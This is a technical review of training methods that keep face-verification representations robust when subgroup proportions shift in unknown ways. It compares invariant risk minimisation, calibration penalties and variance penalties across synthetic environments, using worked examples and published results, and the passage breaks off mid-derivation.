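# Penalising the variance of performance across synthetic environments: robustness to unknown distribution shifts, compared with IRM and VarREx

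## Distribution shift when the changing attribute is unknown

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later applied to. One common form is subpopulation shift, which *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) defines as a change in subgroup proportions between training and test distributions. The subgroups themselves stay the same. A model that does well on average over its training data can still fail when a rare subgroup becomes common.

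Developers who know which proportions will change can collect more of the rare cases or weight them more heavily in training, but often they do not know. *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2024) presents a method for this situation. It draws many small artificial datasets from the training data and adds a penalty to the training loss when the model's performance varies across them.

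### Verification on people the model has never met

Face recognition is a convenient example and the source of much of the evidence. Verification means deciding whether two inputs belong to the same class. For faces, each person is a class, and a passport gate must verify that the traveller is the person in the passport photograph. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain that a neural network converts each photograph into a vector of numbers, and the system declares a match if the similarity between two vectors reaches a threshold. The function that maps an input to its vector is called the representation, and the rest of this subject concerns how to learn a good one.

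The network stores no information about individual travellers, and it has usually never processed a photograph of a given traveller before. Machine-learning researchers call this an open-world or zero-shot setting, because the classes it meets in use were not in the training set. The network has to learn from one set of people which features distinguish people in general, so the composition of that set matters. If the set consists mostly of one kind of person, the features that distinguish people of that kind from one another may dominate.

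Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The rate of false positives (two different people declared the same) often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the rate of false negatives often varied by a factor of less than 3. False positives were generally most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones, but several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. The NIST team treats the developer's location as a proxy for the people in the training photographs, which would explain the reversal. This evidence is only suggestive, because NIST tested the algorithms as submitted, trained none of them and did not investigate causes. NIST's summary page, *FRTE Demographics*, lists under-representation in the training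 images as one possible cause of false-positive differences. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September 2026 that the disparities remain.

Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Frequency Matters*. They trained one network on a dataset with four ethnic subsets of about 7,000 people each, and four more networks of the same design, each with one subset left out. They tested all five on 6,000 pairs of photographs per group, and half of the pairs showed the same person in both photographs.

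| Group in the test pairs | Accuracy, all four groups in training | Accuracy, this group left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| African | 92.92% | 80.25% |
| Asian | 93.30% | 83.97% |
| Caucasian | 95.67% | 90.88% |
| Indian | 94.02% | 90.17% |

Leaving a group out also removes a quarter of the training data, but that cannot account for much of the loss, because the network trained without African faces lost less than one percentage point on each of the other three groups. However, a missing group is a more extreme condition than a rare one. The balanced network still had a gap of almost three points between African and Caucasian pairs, so the composition of the training data is one of several causes of uneven performance.

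In this experiment the researchers chose the attribute themselves. An attribute here is a property of classes, such as a person's hair colour or a butterfly species' family, whose frequency may change between training and use. The attribute mixture is the set of proportions in which its values occur. Work on fair face recognition usually starts from a named attribute. For example, *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) evaluates fairness across ethnic groups and leaves other demographic attributes to future work. But the population using a building's face recognition system may change in age, in hairstyle, in how many people wear glasses, or in something that nobody thought to record.

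### The formal problem

Slavutsky and Benjamini state the problem as follows. Let z be an input and c its class. Every class has some value a of an attribute A. The training classes come from a distribution P_C and the classes in use from a distribution Q_C, with

P_C(c) = ∫ P(c | a) P_A(a) da

Q_C(c) = ∫ P(c | a) Q_A(a) da

P(c | a), the distribution of classes that share a given attribute value, is the same in both lines. Only the attribute distribution changes, from P_A to Q_A. The distribution of inputs within a class, P(z | c), also stays fixed. In the paper's example, blond people make up 80% of the training set but 10% of the people in deployment. The distribution of individuals among blond people stays the same, as does the distribution of photographs of each person. A new camera or a change in lighting would violate these assumptions by altering P(z | c).

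The learner knows neither Q_A nor A. The training data contain inputs and class labels, but they don't record the attribute or indicate which property it might be.

Verification data consists of pairs of inputs, labelled y = 1 (positive) if both inputs come from the same class and y = 0 (negative) if they come from different classes. Changing the attribute mixture changes which pairs occur under each label, especially among negative pairs. For example, a set that is 90% dark-haired and 10% blond contains few pairs of two different blond people, but if the proportions are reversed, most negative pairs consist of two blond people. The probability that a given pair is a match can also change, because the pool of non-matching pairs has changed. This differs from covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the label given the input stays the same.

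Training needs a loss that rewards short distances for positive pairs and long ones for negative pairs. A standard choice is the contrastive loss. With d for the distance between the two vectors and m for a margin fixed in advance,

ℓ = y · d² + (1 − y) · max(0, m − d)²

A positive pair adds its squared distance to the loss, while a negative pair adds to the loss only if its distance is less than the margin m. The risk of a model is its expected loss on one distribution. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the smallest average loss on the training data, which estimates the model's risk on the training distribution.

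To judge the trained representation, Slavutsky and Benjamini use the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In this setting it has a simple meaning:

AUC = P(distance of a random positive pair < distance of a random negative pair)

A representation that carries no information about identity has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates identities perfectly has an AUC of 1. The aim is to learn a representation whose AUC is not much lower under the unknown mixture Q_A than under P_A.

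The AUC is convenient for research because it does not depend on a threshold, but Grother and colleagues point out that most deployed biometric systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody. Two groups can have the same AUC and very different false positive rates at that threshold if all distances in one group are somewhat shorter. Robustness in AUC therefore does not guarantee equal error rates in a deployed system.

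### Why the usual remedies need to know the attribute

The simplest remedy is to change the proportions in the training data. Resampling draws more examples from rare groups or fewer from common ones, and reweighting achieves a similar effect by multiplying losses by weights. To match the future mixture exactly, a class with attribute value a would need the weight Q_A(a)/P_A(a). Computing this weight requires knowing which attribute matters, which value each training class has, and how common each value will be in use. A developer who doesn't know the future frequencies can aim for equal shares instead, but this still requires knowing the attribute and its value for each class.

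Worst-case training removes the need to forecast the mixture. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which treats the training distribution as a mixture of m groups and minimises the largest group risk:

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ)]

The risk on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A model with a small worst-group risk therefore has a small risk on every mixture, including the one found in deployment, even when Q_A is unknown.

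Group DRO can also work well. In one experiment, models predicted hair colour in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with groups formed from hair colour and gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. A model trained by ERM reached 94.8% average test accuracy but 41.1% on its worst group. Group DRO trained to convergence with ordinary regularisation also reached 41.1% on the worst group, because a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no worst group to improve. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% on the worst group and 91.8% on average.

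Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues explicitly assume that the training data are triplets of input, answer and group. Later authors treat this assumption as the method's main practical weakness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, call such labels costly or infeasible to collect for large datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that group DRO also needs them for the validation samples, so manual labelling will often be necessary. When A is unknown, annotators cannot provide these labels at all, because nobody has identified the property they would need to label.

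Worst-case training can also be done without groups, by guarding against every distribution near the training distribution, but this tends to be pessimistic. As Sagawa and colleagues explain, a broad family of possible distributions includes implausible ones, and the model then uses capacity on those. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) takes a middle course. It assumes that a simple function of the input can identify the groups that shift, and restricts the worst case to such groups. It therefore replaces knowledge of A with an assumption about the form of A, and every method that follows does something similar.

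Slavutsky and Benjamini also object that these methods assume the same classes in training and in use. This seems the lesser problem, because once verification is treated as a question about pairs, the only possible answers are "same" and "different", and those do not change. They make this observation themselves to borrow tools from closed-world classification. The larger problem is the missing attribute, which rules out resampling and group DRO.

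### The penalised objective

The borrowed tools work with environments. An environment is a set of data from one distribution, and different environments have different distributions. In the original literature the environments are usually given, for example as photographs from several hospitals. If a model performs equally well in hospitals that differ in many respects, that is some reason to expect it to perform well in the next one. The general objective, for a representation g with parameters θ and a set E of training environments, is

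min over θ of Σ_{e in E} ℓ^e(g_θ) + λ · R(g_θ, E)

Here ℓ^e is the average loss in environment e, and R is a balancing penalty that grows when some quantity differs between environments. The parameter λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the average loss. When λ = 0, training reduces to ERM on the pooled environments.

Neither the loss term nor the variance penalty is enough alone. If a representation maps every photograph to the same vector, all distances are zero and performance is equally useless in every environment, so a penalty on differences in loss or AUC vanishes. Only the loss term rules this solution out. With a very large λ, training may therefore equalise performance by making the model worse in the environments where it did well.

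Methods in this family differ mainly in what the penalty R measures. In invariant risk minimisation (IRM), R measures whether one classifier is optimal in every environment. Variance risk extrapolation (VarREx) penalises the variance of the loss across environments, and Slavutsky and Benjamini's VarAUC penalises the variance of the AUC.

When the attribute is unknown, there is only one training set, with no known groups, such as hospitals, to compare. Wang and colleagues describe the remaining task as building training environments that can stand in for the unknown groups. These synthetic environments are made by sampling, partitioning or reweighting the training data. Slavutsky and Benjamini sample a few classes at a time, so that the attribute mixture varies by chance between samples.

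The natural way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one that does best on rare groups in held-out data, but this requires group labels, which depend on the unknown attribute. The problem is widespread. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that some of the methods it compares can train without group labels, but all of them use group information to select the final model. A developer who claims robustness to an unknown attribute therefore has to explain how they set λ without it.

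### Why average loss favours the majority's features

Slavutsky and Benjamini built a small model in which the failure of ERM is open to calculation. Every input is a list of numbers, or coordinates. Each class has a centre c, and the inputs of that class scatter around the centre with variance ν_z in every coordinate:

z | c ~ N(c, ν_z · I)

The centres themselves vary from class to class. A coordinate is useful for verification if the centres lie far apart on it compared with the scatter inside a class, that is, if the class variance is large relative to ν_z. There are two types of class, a₁ and a₂, and the type is the hidden attribute. The class variances take three values, with 0 < ν⁻ < ν_z ≤ ν₀ < ν⁺, and they depend on the type:

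| Coordinates | How many | Class variance for type a₁ | Class variance for type a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | d₀ | ν₀ | ν₀ |
| Serving a₁ | d₁ | ν⁺ | ν⁻ |
| Serving a₂ | d₂ | ν⁻ | ν⁺ |

A shared coordinate separates classes of both types moderately well. A coordinate specific to a₁ separates classes of type a₁ very well but hardly separates those of type a₂ at all, and the reverse holds for coordinates specific to a₂. The proportion ρ of training classes that have type a₁ is well above one half, but most classes the model meets in use have type a₂.

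Some evidence from real systems supports the idea that different features matter for different groups. Huber and colleagues removed narrow bands of spatial frequency from face photographs and measured how much the similarity scores changed. In their balanced network, low frequencies mattered most for African faces, while higher frequencies mattered more for Asian faces. The parallel is loose because this measures how much a network relies on a feature, not how well the feature separates people.

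The model's representation multiplies each coordinate by a weight w, and the distance d between two inputs is the squared Euclidean distance between their weighted versions. The loss is a version of the contrastive loss without the cut-off at the margin m, so every negative pair contributes (m − d)². Removing the cut-off gives the expected loss an exact formula. Training sets the weight given to each group of coordinates.

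Proposition 1 of the paper concerns the weights that minimise this expected loss on the training distribution. It gives two bounds, h_l and h_u, which depend on ρ and the variances. If

h_l < (d₂ + 2)/(d₁ + 2) < h_u

then for ρ > ½ the coordinates that serve a₁ receive at least as much total squared weight as the coordinates that serve a₂:

d₂ · w̄₂² ≤ d₁ · w̄₁²

where w̄₁² and w̄₂² are the average squared weights in the two groups. The best representation for the training mixture therefore leans towards the features of the majority, and those features separate the new majority poorly after the shift.

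The condition holds only if the minority type has more coordinates than the majority type, because h_l is greater than 1 whenever ρ > ½. The paper describes it as requiring d₁ and d₂ to be "relatively similar". With the variances from the paper's simulation (ν_z = ν₀ = 1, ν⁺ = 2, ν⁻ = 0.1) and ρ = 0.9, the bounds are about 1.87 and 2.20. If ten coordinates serve the majority, the proposition then covers the cases where 21 to 24 serve the minority. In one respect the result is stronger than the paper's description suggests, since the majority's coordinates keep their lead even when outnumbered two to one.

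It also means that the proposition does not cover the most natural case, d₁ = d₂, which is the one in the simulation. That case rests on the exact formula for the optimal weights, which the authors derive in an appendix and plot. In the plot for d₁ = d₂ = 10, the coordinates serving a₁ take priority when ρ is above one half and those serving a₂ when it is below. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, as the authors say, so there is no conflict. Minimising their expected loss at the values above, with d₀ = 5 and d₁ = d₂ = 10, puts about 60% of the total squared weight on the majority's coordinates, 27% on the shared ones and 13% on the minority's. (These percentages, like the numerical bounds, are calculations from the paper's formulas and do not appear in the paper.)

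What ERM learns depends on the number of coordinates as well as the mixture. In the paper's plot, with d₁ = 10 and d₂ = 5, the coordinates serving a₁ take priority at every value of ρ. A large enough d₂ has the opposite effect. A type of class can therefore prevail even when it is rare, if many features serve it.

The imbalance comes from how negative pairs are sampled. If 90% of classes have type a₁ and the members of a pair are drawn independently from the mixture, then 81% of negative pairs consist of two a₁ classes, 18% are mixed, and 1% consist of two a₂ classes. Training therefore includes few examples of separating two a₂ classes from each other, which is the task that will matter most after the shift.

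### A worked example on one coordinate

The following calculation is original, but it uses Slavutsky and Benjamini's model and variances. It gives the AUC of a representation that keeps only one coordinate.

Set the within-class variance to 1. The two members of a positive pair share a centre, so their difference has variance 1 + 1 = 2. For a negative pair of one type, the centres differ as well, each with variance ν, and the difference has variance 2 + 2ν. Both differences are normal with mean zero. The AUC is the probability that the first is smaller in absolute value than the second. The ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero follows a Cauchy distribution, which leads to

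AUC = (2/π) · arctan(√(1 + ν))

The AUC is 0.667 for ν = 2, 0.515 for ν = 0.1, and 0.608 for the shared value ν = 1. When a negative pair is mixed, with one class of each type, the centres on a type-specific coordinate contribute 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 instead of 2ν, and the AUC is 0.612. On a shared coordinate, mixed pairs do not differ from other pairs.

The overall AUC is the average of these values, weighted by how often each kind of negative pair occurs. Positive pairs don't need weighting because their distances have the same distribution for both types.

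| | Coordinate serving a₁ | Coordinate serving a₂ | Shared coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative pair of two a₁ classes | 0.667 | 0.515 | 0.608 |
| Negative pair of mixed type | 0.612 | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| Negative pair of two a₂ classes | 0.515 | 0.667 | 0.608 |
| Average with 90% a₁ classes | 0.655 | 0.534 | 0.608 |
| Average with 10% a₁ classes | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.608 |

On the training mixture, the majority's coordinate scores highest, at 0.655 against 0.608 for the shared coordinate. After the reversal, it falls to 0.534, close to chance, while the shared coordinate stays at 0.608. Choosing the shared coordinate therefore loses 0.047 before the shift and gains 0.074 after it. The majority's coordinate scores higher than the shared one when type a₁ makes up more than about 55% of the classes, so with even a mild imbalance in the training set, average training performance hides the value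 of the shared feature.

The AUC of the shared coordinate is the same in every mixture, but the AUC of the majority's coordinate varies between 0.515 and 0.667 as the proportion changes. Penalising variation across environments would therefore discourage use of the majority's coordinate, provided that the environments differ in their mixtures.

Slavutsky and Benjamini conclude that a robust representation should prioritise shared features, those that work about equally well for every value of the attribute. In their model, however, a combination of specialised features can also keep performance stable across mixtures, as long as it doesn't neglect any attribute value. With equal weight on one coordinate that works for a₁ and one that works for a₂, the same kind of calculation gives an AUC of 0.658 both before and after the reversal. Two shared coordinates give 0.667 in both cases.

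## Invariant risk minimisation: one optimal classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation was one of the first methods suited to deep networks that compared environments. Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed it in 2019 for a different kind of shift from a change in attribute mixture. In the standard example, most training photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can then classify by background, and it fails on a cow on a beach. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) compares photographs from Ireland, where most cows stand on grass, with photographs from India, where many more stand in city streets. The link between background and animal differs between the two countries, but the link between the animal's shape and its name stays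 the same.

IRM divides a model into a representation φ and a classifier w that turns the representation into a prediction. The aim is to find a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. A representation that retains the background does not meet this condition, because the best classifier for Ireland gives grass more weight than the best classifier for India.

### The two-level problem and the IRMv1 penalty

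Write L_e(f) for the risk of a predictor f in environment e, and w ∘ φ for the predictor that applies w to the output of φ. IRM solves

min over φ and w of Σ_e L_e(w ∘ φ)

subject to the condition that, in every environment e, no other classifier w′ gives a lower L_e(w′ ∘ φ).

The condition is what makes the problem hard, since it contains a minimisation of its own. To check whether a representation qualifies, one has to find the best classifier on top of it in each environment, and every training step that alters φ alters all those classifiers too. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler version, IRMv1. The representation now outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier shrinks to a dummy that multiplies this prediction by a number w, fixed at 1. The penalty is

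R_IRMv1 = Σ_e ( ∂L_e(w · φ)/∂w at w = 1 )²

The derivative measures how much the risk in environment e would change if all predictions were scaled up slightly. For a convex loss, a derivative of zero means that no rescaling of the predictions would lower the risk there. The penalty is zero when this is true in every environment. It replaces R in the general penalised objective, and ordinary gradient descent can train the model.

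With the squared loss ½(φ − y)², a zero derivative amounts to

E_e[φ²] = E_e[φ · y]

This is a single equation per environment, whereas the original condition compares w with every possible classifier. Much of the criticism of IRM concerns what this simplification loses.

### What the condition equalises

For squared and logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues prove that a representation meets the original IRM condition exactly when the expected label given the representation,

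E_e[y | φ(x) = z],

is the same in all environments for every value z that they have in common. In verification, the natural representation of a pair is its distance. The condition then requires that two inputs at a given distance have the same probability of being a match in every environment.

The Gaussian model of Slavutsky and Benjamini illustrates which features the IRM condition excludes. Suppose an environment contains equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, and two inputs have the same value on the coordinate that serves type a₁. The probability that they match is 0.63 if the environment contains only a₁ classes, but 0.51 if it contains only a₂ classes. If the inputs instead have the same value on a shared coordinate, the probability is 0.59 in both environments. (These figures are this report's own calculations from the paper's variances.) The IRM condition therefore rejects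 the specialised coordinate used alone and accepts the shared one, as desired.

The IRM condition does not restrict the level of risk. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features, x₁ and x₂. In every environment, the expected label is 0.3·x₁ given x₁ and 0.3·x₂ given x₂. How often x₂ is zero, and so uninformative, varies between environments and is controlled by a parameter θ between −1/6 and 1/3. The predictor based on x₁ has a risk of 0.47 in every environment, and the predictor based on x₂ has a risk of 0.47 + 0.09θ. Both satisfy the IRM condition. If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM selects the x₂ predictor because its average risk is lower, although its risk approaches 0.50 in unseen environments where θ is near 1/3. A penalty on differences in risk would favour the x₁ predictor if θ varied across the training environments.

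IRM's tolerance of unequal risk can also be an advantage. Some environments are harder than others, for example because their photographs are blurred, and no representation can make them as easy as the rest.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM on Colored MNIST, a dataset they made by colouring grey images of handwritten digits red or green. The task is to classify each digit as 0–4 or 5–9. The label is deliberately wrong for 25% of the images, so a classifier that recognises every digit matches the label 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments, but a classifier that uses colour alone drops from an average accuracy of 85% in training to 10% in the test environment.

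In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) obtained exactly these two figures with ERM, 85% in training and 10% on the test. A network trained on images whose colour was unrelated to the label reached 74% on both. IRMv1 scored 23% or 66% on the test, depending on the optimisation method.

Kamath and colleagues reduced the task to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour, so they could calculate exact solutions. With labels of +1 and −1 and squared loss, the ERM predictor has a risk of 0.985 in the test environment, which is worse than the 0.5 of a predictor that always outputs zero. IRM uses only the digit and has a risk of 0.375 in both the training and test environments. With an unlimited penalty weight, IRMv1 finds the same solution here.

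Kamath and colleagues point out that IRMv1's early success on the real images came from a network selected partly by its accuracy in the test environment. When they drew the settings at random for both methods, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they chose the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective, as a developer without test data might, it did notably worse than a predictor that always outputs zero.

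### Calibration in every environment: CLOvE

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, reach the IRM condition through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities are correct, so that 90% of the patients to whom it assigns a 90% probability of illness are ill. Suppose that the true figure for these patients is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another. The features behind the prediction then indicate different probabilities of illness in the two hospitals, which suggests that the classifier relies on an unstable correlation.

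If a classifier is calibrated in every environment, the expected label given its prediction is the same in all of them, which is the IRM condition. Conversely, Wald and colleagues prove that if a classifier meets this condition, its output can be transformed to make it calibrated in every training environment without increasing its squared error.

Their penalty, Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE), builds on an earlier measure of miscalibration. For each example i in an environment with n examples, let s_i be the classifier's confidence in its answer and b_i be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The contribution of the environment is

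(1/n²) · Σ_{i,j} (b_i − s_i) · (b_j − s_j) · K(s_i, s_j)

The kernel K is largest when two examples have similar confidence. If the classifier is overconfident on many examples at about the same confidence level, the products of their errors are positive and add up, but if the errors at that level go equally often in both directions, the products cancel. CLOvE adds these terms over all environments, and the sum is zero only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated in each one. A classifier that always predicts the overall frequency of the label is calibrated but useless, so training still needs the ordinary loss, as with other balancing penalties.

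Wald and colleagues tested CLOvE on datasets with real environments by retraining the top layers of finished networks with it. For networks that ERM had trained to recognise land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. For detecting tumour tissue, accuracy at an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8%. Across 300 networks they trained on Colored MNIST, test accuracy had a correlation of −0.92 with average calibration error and −0.59 with the IRMv1 penalty, both measured in the training environments.

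These gains may not carry over to verification measured by AUC. On a dataset of toxic online comments, which involves a shift in subpopulations, CLOvE raised the ERM network's accuracy across demographic groups from 63.7% to 80.4%. However, a much simpler correction, which applies an increasing function to the finished network's outputs, already achieved 79.0%. Such a function cannot reverse the order of two examples, so it leaves the AUC unchanged apart from ties. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore came from better-placed decision thresholds.

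### How many environments IRM needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines IRM in a model with two kinds of Gaussian features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the average values of the environmental features for each label depend on the environment. The learner knows each environment's exact distribution.

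If the inputs are a linear function of these features, whether IRM discards the environmental features depends on whether the number of training environments, E, exceeds the number of environmental features, d_e. When E > d_e, IRM discards them, except in degenerate cases. When E ≤ d_e and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some representation uses environmental features, satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over that predictor.

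A classifier that uses unstable features can still be optimal in every training environment, because the features can compensate for one another. Suppose that two features have unit variance and that their averages for the label +1 are 3 and 1 in one environment but 1 and 3 in another, with opposite signs for the label −1. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 for the label +1 in both environments and has the same variance, so the same classifier of the sum is optimal in both. In a third environment with averages of −3 and −1, this classifier would be wrong almost every time. Requiring a weighted sum of the features to have the same given average in each of E environments gives E equations, and with at least E features there are enough weights to satisfy them all.

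A dataset from five hospitals will usually have at least five environmental features. A developer can draw thousands of synthetic environments, but this avoids the problem only if they differ in the relevant respects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments do not vary the right factors. In the two-type model, every synthetic environment mixes the same three kinds of negative pair: two a₁ classes, two a₂ classes, or one of each. Drawing more environments improves the estimates but does not add a fourth kind.

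If only the attribute mixture changes, however, the deployment data are a blend of the same three kinds of pair. Wald and colleagues note that a classifier calibrated in several environments is also calibrated on any linear combination of their distributions. A score calibrated on each kind of pair would therefore remain calibrated under the unknown mixture Q_A, however many features there are. This reasoning does not apply to a new kind of class or a new camera.

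A result by Kamath and colleagues also favours the mixture setting. It applies when there are finitely many inputs and labels and their probabilities are analytic functions of some parameter, roughly meaning that their values on a small interval determine them everywhere. Almost any two distinct environments are then enough to identify every predictor that meets the original IRM condition in all environments. The distribution of pairs is analytic because it is a quadratic function of the attribute proportion ρ. However, the result assumes that the distributions are known exactly, and the corresponding result for IRMv1 requires infinitely many environments.

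### How a near-zero penalty can hide ordinary behaviour

For inputs that are a non-linear function of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRMv1 condition but still fails to generalise. They draw a ball around the average of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its data. The representation retains only the invariant features inside these balls and all the features outside them, where it behaves like the ERM solution.

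The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8), where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With 100 environmental features and ε = 2, this is about four inputs in a million. The penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so it is practically zero. But a test environment whose average is far enough from all training averages lies almost entirely outside the balls, where the predictor matches ERM. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on more than about 97% of the test inputs. The same argument applies to several alternatives to IRM, including the penalty on the variance of risk.

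The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and may score better on the objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where each one is. Synthetic environments from one dataset overlap heavily because the same class appears in many of them, so this failure seems less of a threat there. Even so, a small penalty on the training environments is weak evidence of robustness to distant ones.

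### The gap between IRMv1 and invariance

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, Kamath and colleagues changed the proportions so that the label was wrong for only 10% of the digits, and the colour disagreed with the label 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments. The digit is now the better predictor in both, which ought to make the task easier. These are the risks of the exact solutions:

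| Environment | ERM | Original IRM | IRMv1, unlimited penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, colour wrong 25% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, colour wrong 90% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does and performs worse at test time. As the penalty weight grows, the solution moves steadily away from ERM in the wrong direction. Adding training environments does not help if the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them.

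A calculation from the published solution shows that the predictor passes the IRMv1 test because its errors cancel in the single average the test checks. In the first training environment, when digit and colour both point to +1, the average label is 0.946 and the predictor outputs 0.956, slightly too high. When the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1, the average label is 0.385 and the predictor outputs 0.294, too low. CLOvE compares predictions with outcomes at each confidence level, so the errors do not cancel, and Wald and colleagues show that it recovers the invariant predictor in this example.

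Neural networks trained on the corresponding images had about the same test loss with IRMv1 as with ERM. Kamath and colleagues saw the expected disadvantage of IRMv1 more clearly only when they used a network that processed shape and colour separately.

They also found that exact invariance is fragile when data are limited. In one example, IRMv1 would find the invariant predictor from three environments. Shifting the frequencies by at most 0.005, as sampling might, left the always-zero predictor as the only one that satisfied all the equations. The penalty weight λ must therefore stay moderate and can safely grow only as the environments contain more data. This matters for synthetic environments, which may contain a few dozen pairs each.

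### Optimisation failures and a repair

Huh and Baidya trace the gap to the fact that IRM never compares environments directly. The original condition requires, separately in each environment, that the expected label given the prediction equal a fixed function of the prediction. The environments agree only because that function is the same for all of them. IRMv1 replaces the fixed function with an average, such as E_e[φ²], that depends on the environment, so each environment can satisfy its own equation without agreeing with the others.

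The equations also make training difficult. In a linear example with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments, each equation describes an ellipse, and the ellipses meet at four points. One is the invariant solution, another is the predictor that always outputs zero, and the other two use the spurious feature. Depending on where it started, gradient descent could end at any of several local minima, and most runs missed the invariant solution.

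Their alternative, MRI, reverses the condition by requiring the average prediction given the label to be the same in all environments. The simplified version, MRI-v1, requires only that E_e[φ · y] be equal across environments. For a linear predictor this constraint is linear, so there is a single optimum. With more than d_s environments in general position, where d_s is the number of spurious features, the constraint eliminates all the spurious features.

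They also replaced the plain penalty with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a correction term that accumulates each equation's remaining violation during training, so the penalty weight does not need to be extremely large. They tested both changes on the original Colored MNIST and on a version with 10% wrong labels. In that version, colour agreed with the label 100% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

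| Training method | Test accuracy, 25% wrong labels | Test loss | Test accuracy, 10% wrong labels | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 1.44 | 80% | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, plain penalty | 23% | 0.69 | 52% | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 0.69 | 91% | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, plain penalty | 63% | 0.66 | 86% | 0.40 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 65% | 0.64 | 90% | 0.29 |
| ERM, colour unrelated to label | 74% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.24 |

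With the plain penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to the always-zero predictor, whose loss is 0.69. Better optimisation alone raised its accuracy on the original task from 23% to 66%, so much of its poor record comes from how people train it. On the easier task, IRMv1 is as accurate as MRI-v1 and is weaker only in its loss, which is 0.47 compared with 0.29. This can happen when a predictor still relies somewhat on colour, but not enough to change its final answers.

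MRI assumes that the label and the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. Slavutsky and Benjamini's synthetic environments can meet the label assumption by design, because they contain equal numbers of positive and negative pairs. In the Gaussian model, distances on the shared coordinates also have the same distribution in every mixture. MRI would therefore be a natural penalty to try for verification, but Slavutsky and Benjamini compared only IRM, CLOvE, VarREx and VarAUC. Huh and Baidya found that neither IRMv1 nor MRI-v1 significantly improved on ERM in two image collections whose environments barely overlap.

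### IRM's standing in 2026

On real data with known environments, IRM has no consistent advantage over ERM. In experiments by Wald and colleagues, before any calibration, IRM scored 31.3% to ERM's 32.6% on satellite images, 70.9% to 66.7% on tumour tissue, and 40.6% to 63.7% on toxic comments. The tumour tissue results varied so much between runs that IRM's four-point lead there means little.

Researchers still use IRM as a component of other methods. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) includes an invariant-risk step in a method that generates data as they would have looked under a different intervention. Its main theorem bounds the excess risk, with one term for the added risk from enforcing stability across environments. The theorem assumes that the penalty approximates invariance properly, and this assumption fails for IRMv1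 in the two-bit example. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, credit IRM with extending invariance to neural networks but describe penalising the variance of risks as more stable in practice. They make this remark in their review of earlier work and don't base it on a new comparison.

### Why the gradient penalty is noisy on sampled pairs

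Slavutsky and Benjamini used IRMv1 as one of the penalties on their synthetic environments and observed noisier convergence than with the variance penalties. The contrastive loss helps to explain this. Their distance is based on the angle between two vectors, which does not change when both vectors grow, so a dummy multiplier has an effect only if it acts on the distance d. For one pair, the derivative of the loss at w = 1 is then

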